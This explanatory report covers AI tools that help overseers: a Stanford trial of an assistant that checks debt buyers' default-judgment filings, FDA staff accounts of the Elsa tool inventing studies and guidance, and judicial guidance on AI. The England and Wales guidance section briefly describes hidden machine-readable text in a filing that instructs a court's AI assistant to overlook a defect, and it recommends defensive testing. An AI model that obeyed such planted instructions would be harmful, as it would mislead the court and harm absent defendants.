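| Debtor's last known address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| A request no larger than the complaint allows | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Every later owner of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
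| A valid sworn declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 | 145 | 77 |

Students with the assistant caught more defects and raised about half as many false alarms, so it helped them tell real defects from apparent ones rather than making them more sceptical of everything. They also worked 26% faster, saving about a minute and a half per case, and their confidence hardly changed.

The fall in false alarms is better established than the rise in defects caught. Six of the eight extra catches came from one requirement, the comparison between the amount requested and the amount in the complaint, and false alarms also rose on that requirement. Eleven of the reviewed cases had a defect that should have prevented judgment. Students caught eight of these defects without the assistant and nine with it. In the first version of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*,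 which included a few more cases, students with the assistant caught slightly fewer of the minor technical defects than those without it.

Students judged 88% of the requirements correctly on their own and 94% with the assistant. But only 89 of the 1,428 items they checked were defective, so someone who accepted everything the debt buyer filed would also have been right 94% of the time, while catching no defects. A false alarm may create some paperwork for a debt buyer, while a missed defect can cost somebody part of their wages. Reviewing with the assistant is better than accepting everything if a missed defect is at least 4% worse than a false alarm, but reviewing alone is better only if a missed defect is more than twice as bad.

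Differences in reporting can make these results hard to compare. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) says that AI support can reduce errors by 53% and time by 33%. Those figures match the best statistically significant results for single requirements in the first version, while the later figures imply about 46% fewer errors across all seven. The researchers' headline figure, a 6% gain in accuracy, describes the same improvement but is smaller because accuracy was already high.

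The assistant alone was right on about 93% of the requirements, slightly less often than students using it, though the difference was not statistically significant. The students' result was still better than the average for people working with AI in Vaccaro's analysis, probably because the students could check each recommendation against a page of the file.

### Getting reviewers to read the file

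The design discourages court staff from accepting the assistant's output unread. They must answer each small question themselves, and every recommendation includes a quotation that links to the highlighted passage on the original page. Students corrected most of the assistant's errors. They also accepted some mistakes that students working alone had avoided, but correct recommendations helped them more often than wrong ones hurt.

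The trial can't show how much of this was due to the citations, because nobody used the assistant without them. No group saw the quotations without the recommendations, either. That comparison would be useful, because quotations without a verdict had worked better in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. The court could hide each recommendation until the reviewer has given her own answer, though this would probably use up some of the time saved.

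A four-hour session is also weak evidence of how an attorney will behave after three months in which the assistant has nearly always been right. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court for this reason, and Stanford University (2026) reported in August that the team was piloting the tool. The court could also slip a few files with known defects into the ordinary workload and see whether staff still catch them. The tool's effect could be larger at the court than in the trial, because the court's staff, unlike the students, don't normally use an explicit checklist and have less than half as much time. In a random sample of more than 90 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment.

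The researchers also changed defendants' names to suggest different races and genders, to test whether the assistant treated them differently. Its accuracy varied by less than one percentage point.

A more basic limitation is that papers can meet all seven requirements and still be wrong. The defendant may have already paid, or the debt may belong to someone else with the same name. A defendant who came to court could say so. The assistant reads only what the debt buyer filed, so it can make the technical objections a defendant's lawyer would have made but can't supply facts that only the defendant knows.

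### What Elsa does at the FDA

The FDA introduced Elsa, an AI tool, in June 2025 to help staff read, write and summarise. The agency said it was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical protocols (the plans for trials on people) and to choose sites for inspection. Elsa could also summarise reports of side effects and compare product labels. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said a reviewer had told him that a task that once took two or three days now took six minutes.

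Staff who spoke to a trade publication that month had mixed experiences with Elsa, according to *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025). One reviewer uploaded test reports, asked Elsa about them and compared them with international standards. The reviewer checked the answers and found only two minor mistakes. When other officials asked Elsa who ran the agency, it named a commissioner who had left.

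In July 2025, CNN reported more serious errors after speaking to six current and former FDA employees, according to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. Three had found Elsa helpful for tasks such as meeting notes and summaries, but three said it cited studies that did not exist. Employees also said it misrepresented real research. One said, "Anything that you don’t have time to double-check is unreliable." CNN also reported, in an article republished by NBC Palm Springs (2025), that Elsa could not open many of the documents reviewers needed.

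In *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'*, a reviewer told NOTUS that Elsa had also invented FDA guidance. The text was believable enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for it. The reviewer stopped using Elsa for letters to drug companies when those letters cited guidance. A government spokesperson replied that all such models "inherently hallucinate" and that the agency had added safeguards and training. Makary said that staff did not have to use the tool.

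These accounts are fairly consistent. Elsa seems to have done better when a reviewer gave it a document than when it relied on what the model had learned in training. The Default Assistant's software discards any quotation that isn't in the file, so it never relies on training for its evidence. But a handful of anonymous interviews can't show how often Elsa was wrong, and staff with strong views may have been more willing to talk.

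### Changes to Elsa by late 2026

Elsa originally ran on Anthropic's Claude. In February 2026, President Trump ordered a change of model after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, as Chew and Yang (2026) recount in *Elsa's AI Model Migration*. The FDA moved Elsa to Google's Gemini, so whatever reviewers had learned about Claude's typical mistakes may no longer apply.

In May, the FDA launched Elsa 4.0 with web search and better search of large document collections. It also combined more than 40 sources of application and submission data in a platform called HALO, and began connecting Elsa to it so that staff would not need to upload each document. This should help with the missing documents that staff complained about in 2025. According to the announcement, human experts verify all inputs, analysis and outputs, but it includes no error rates, and neither did the announcement of the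 original launch.

In *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, Athni (2026) warns that because so much data is connected, one mistake could spread through a review. Athni also worries that reviewers who rely on summaries will gradually lose the skill to notice when a summary is wrong. Thorough checking takes staff, and the FDA lost about 3,500 of them in April 2025, though it later rehired some. The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

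AI use has spread at the FDA. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, testified in April that more than 90% of the agency's reviewers were using AI, according to Sidley's *FDA’s Elsa at Eleven Months*. Makary and the agency's chief AI officer have since left, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, describes uncertainty about who oversees the work. In December the agency got another acting commissioner, Sara Brenner, as Bascom and Cooper (2026) report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*. The FDA now calls its AI "super intelligence", the term it says federal agencies now use under an executive order (FDA, 2026).

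Public evidence shows that reviewers use Elsa and that it made some serious errors in 2025, but not whether the current version helps them catch misleading claims.

### A short checklist and a general assistant

The Stanford team could measure the Default Assistant's errors because each requirement had an answer that three people could look up. Much of an FDA review depends on judgment instead. For example, a reviewer assessing a new implant may have to combine trial results, records on similar devices and reports of injuries, and then decide whether the benefits justify the risks, a question on which two competent reviewers could reasonably disagree.

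A checklist could still handle parts of the work. An assistant could list every outcome a company promised in its trial protocol to measure, then cite the page of the final report that gives each result. A missing outcome would be a good reason to question the company. The FDA could test the tool on old submissions, including some with known omissions, by counting how many omissions reviewers caught and how many sound reports they questioned, with and without it. A checklist would miss any problem that nobody had thought to put on it, so reviewers would still need to read the rest of the submission.

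In both settings, the party that wants a favourable decision supplies most of the evidence, and no opponent criticises it. But a company seeking FDA approval can answer questions and has a strong reason to, so an assistant for the FDA could be useful even if it only suggested what to ask. In a default case, the debt buyer can correct its papers, but the defendant, who is most likely to know if they are false, is absent.

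FDA reviewers are trained scientists, so their experience is limited evidence about overseers who lack such training. Anyone can search for a cited study and find that it does not exist, but a layperson would have more trouble noticing that Elsa had misdescribed a real study's statistics, and might not realise that the error mattered. The Default Assistant's users were not laypeople either, but they were new to this kind of case and mostly checked dates, names and amounts. A director with similar training could probably do much of the same work.

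### What official guidance allows court judges to do

*Guidelines Gen AI*, recent guidance for New South Wales judges, states that they should not use generative AI to assess or analyse evidence before giving reasons for judgment. That appears to rule out asking a chatbot whether an expert witness's study is sound.

The Supreme Court of Victoria is somewhat more permissive. Its guidelines prohibit generative AI for judicial decisions but allow court-approved tools for finding material and preparing summaries and chronologies, according to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia’s Supreme Court of Victoria*. Judges must still read or listen to the evidence and find the facts themselves. Brazilian judges may use AI for support but remain responsible for the decision, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers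 and court staff*.

The 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales says they "must always read the underlying documents" (quoted in Kennedys' *AI*). It advises them not to rely on AI for analysis, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025). It also warns about text in a filing that a computer can read but a person can't see (quoted in Doughty Street Chambers' *Updated Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance for judicial office holders*). A party could use such text to instruct a court's AI assistant to overlook a defect. The Default Assistant reads documents written by one side, so the court should test it with hidden instructions before relying on it.

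Lord Justice Birss, a senior English judge, has explained the reasoning behind this guidance. In *Seven key insights*, Matthew Lee quotes him as saying that AI can remind you of something you once knew, but is unsafe for a question whose answer you "cannot recognise as correct". This is a serious difficulty for any overseer who lacks the relevant expertise. Judges have overlooked flaws in research, so many would probably not recognise a correct answer about a study's quality.

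Court judges could answer a smaller question, such as whether an expert's report mentions a control group, if an assistant showed them the page. Guidance like Victoria's might allow an assistant to find that passage, but the judge would still have to decide what a missing control group meant for the case. Someone with scientific training would need to write a list of such questions, and courts could test it on sound and flawed reports before giving it to judges.
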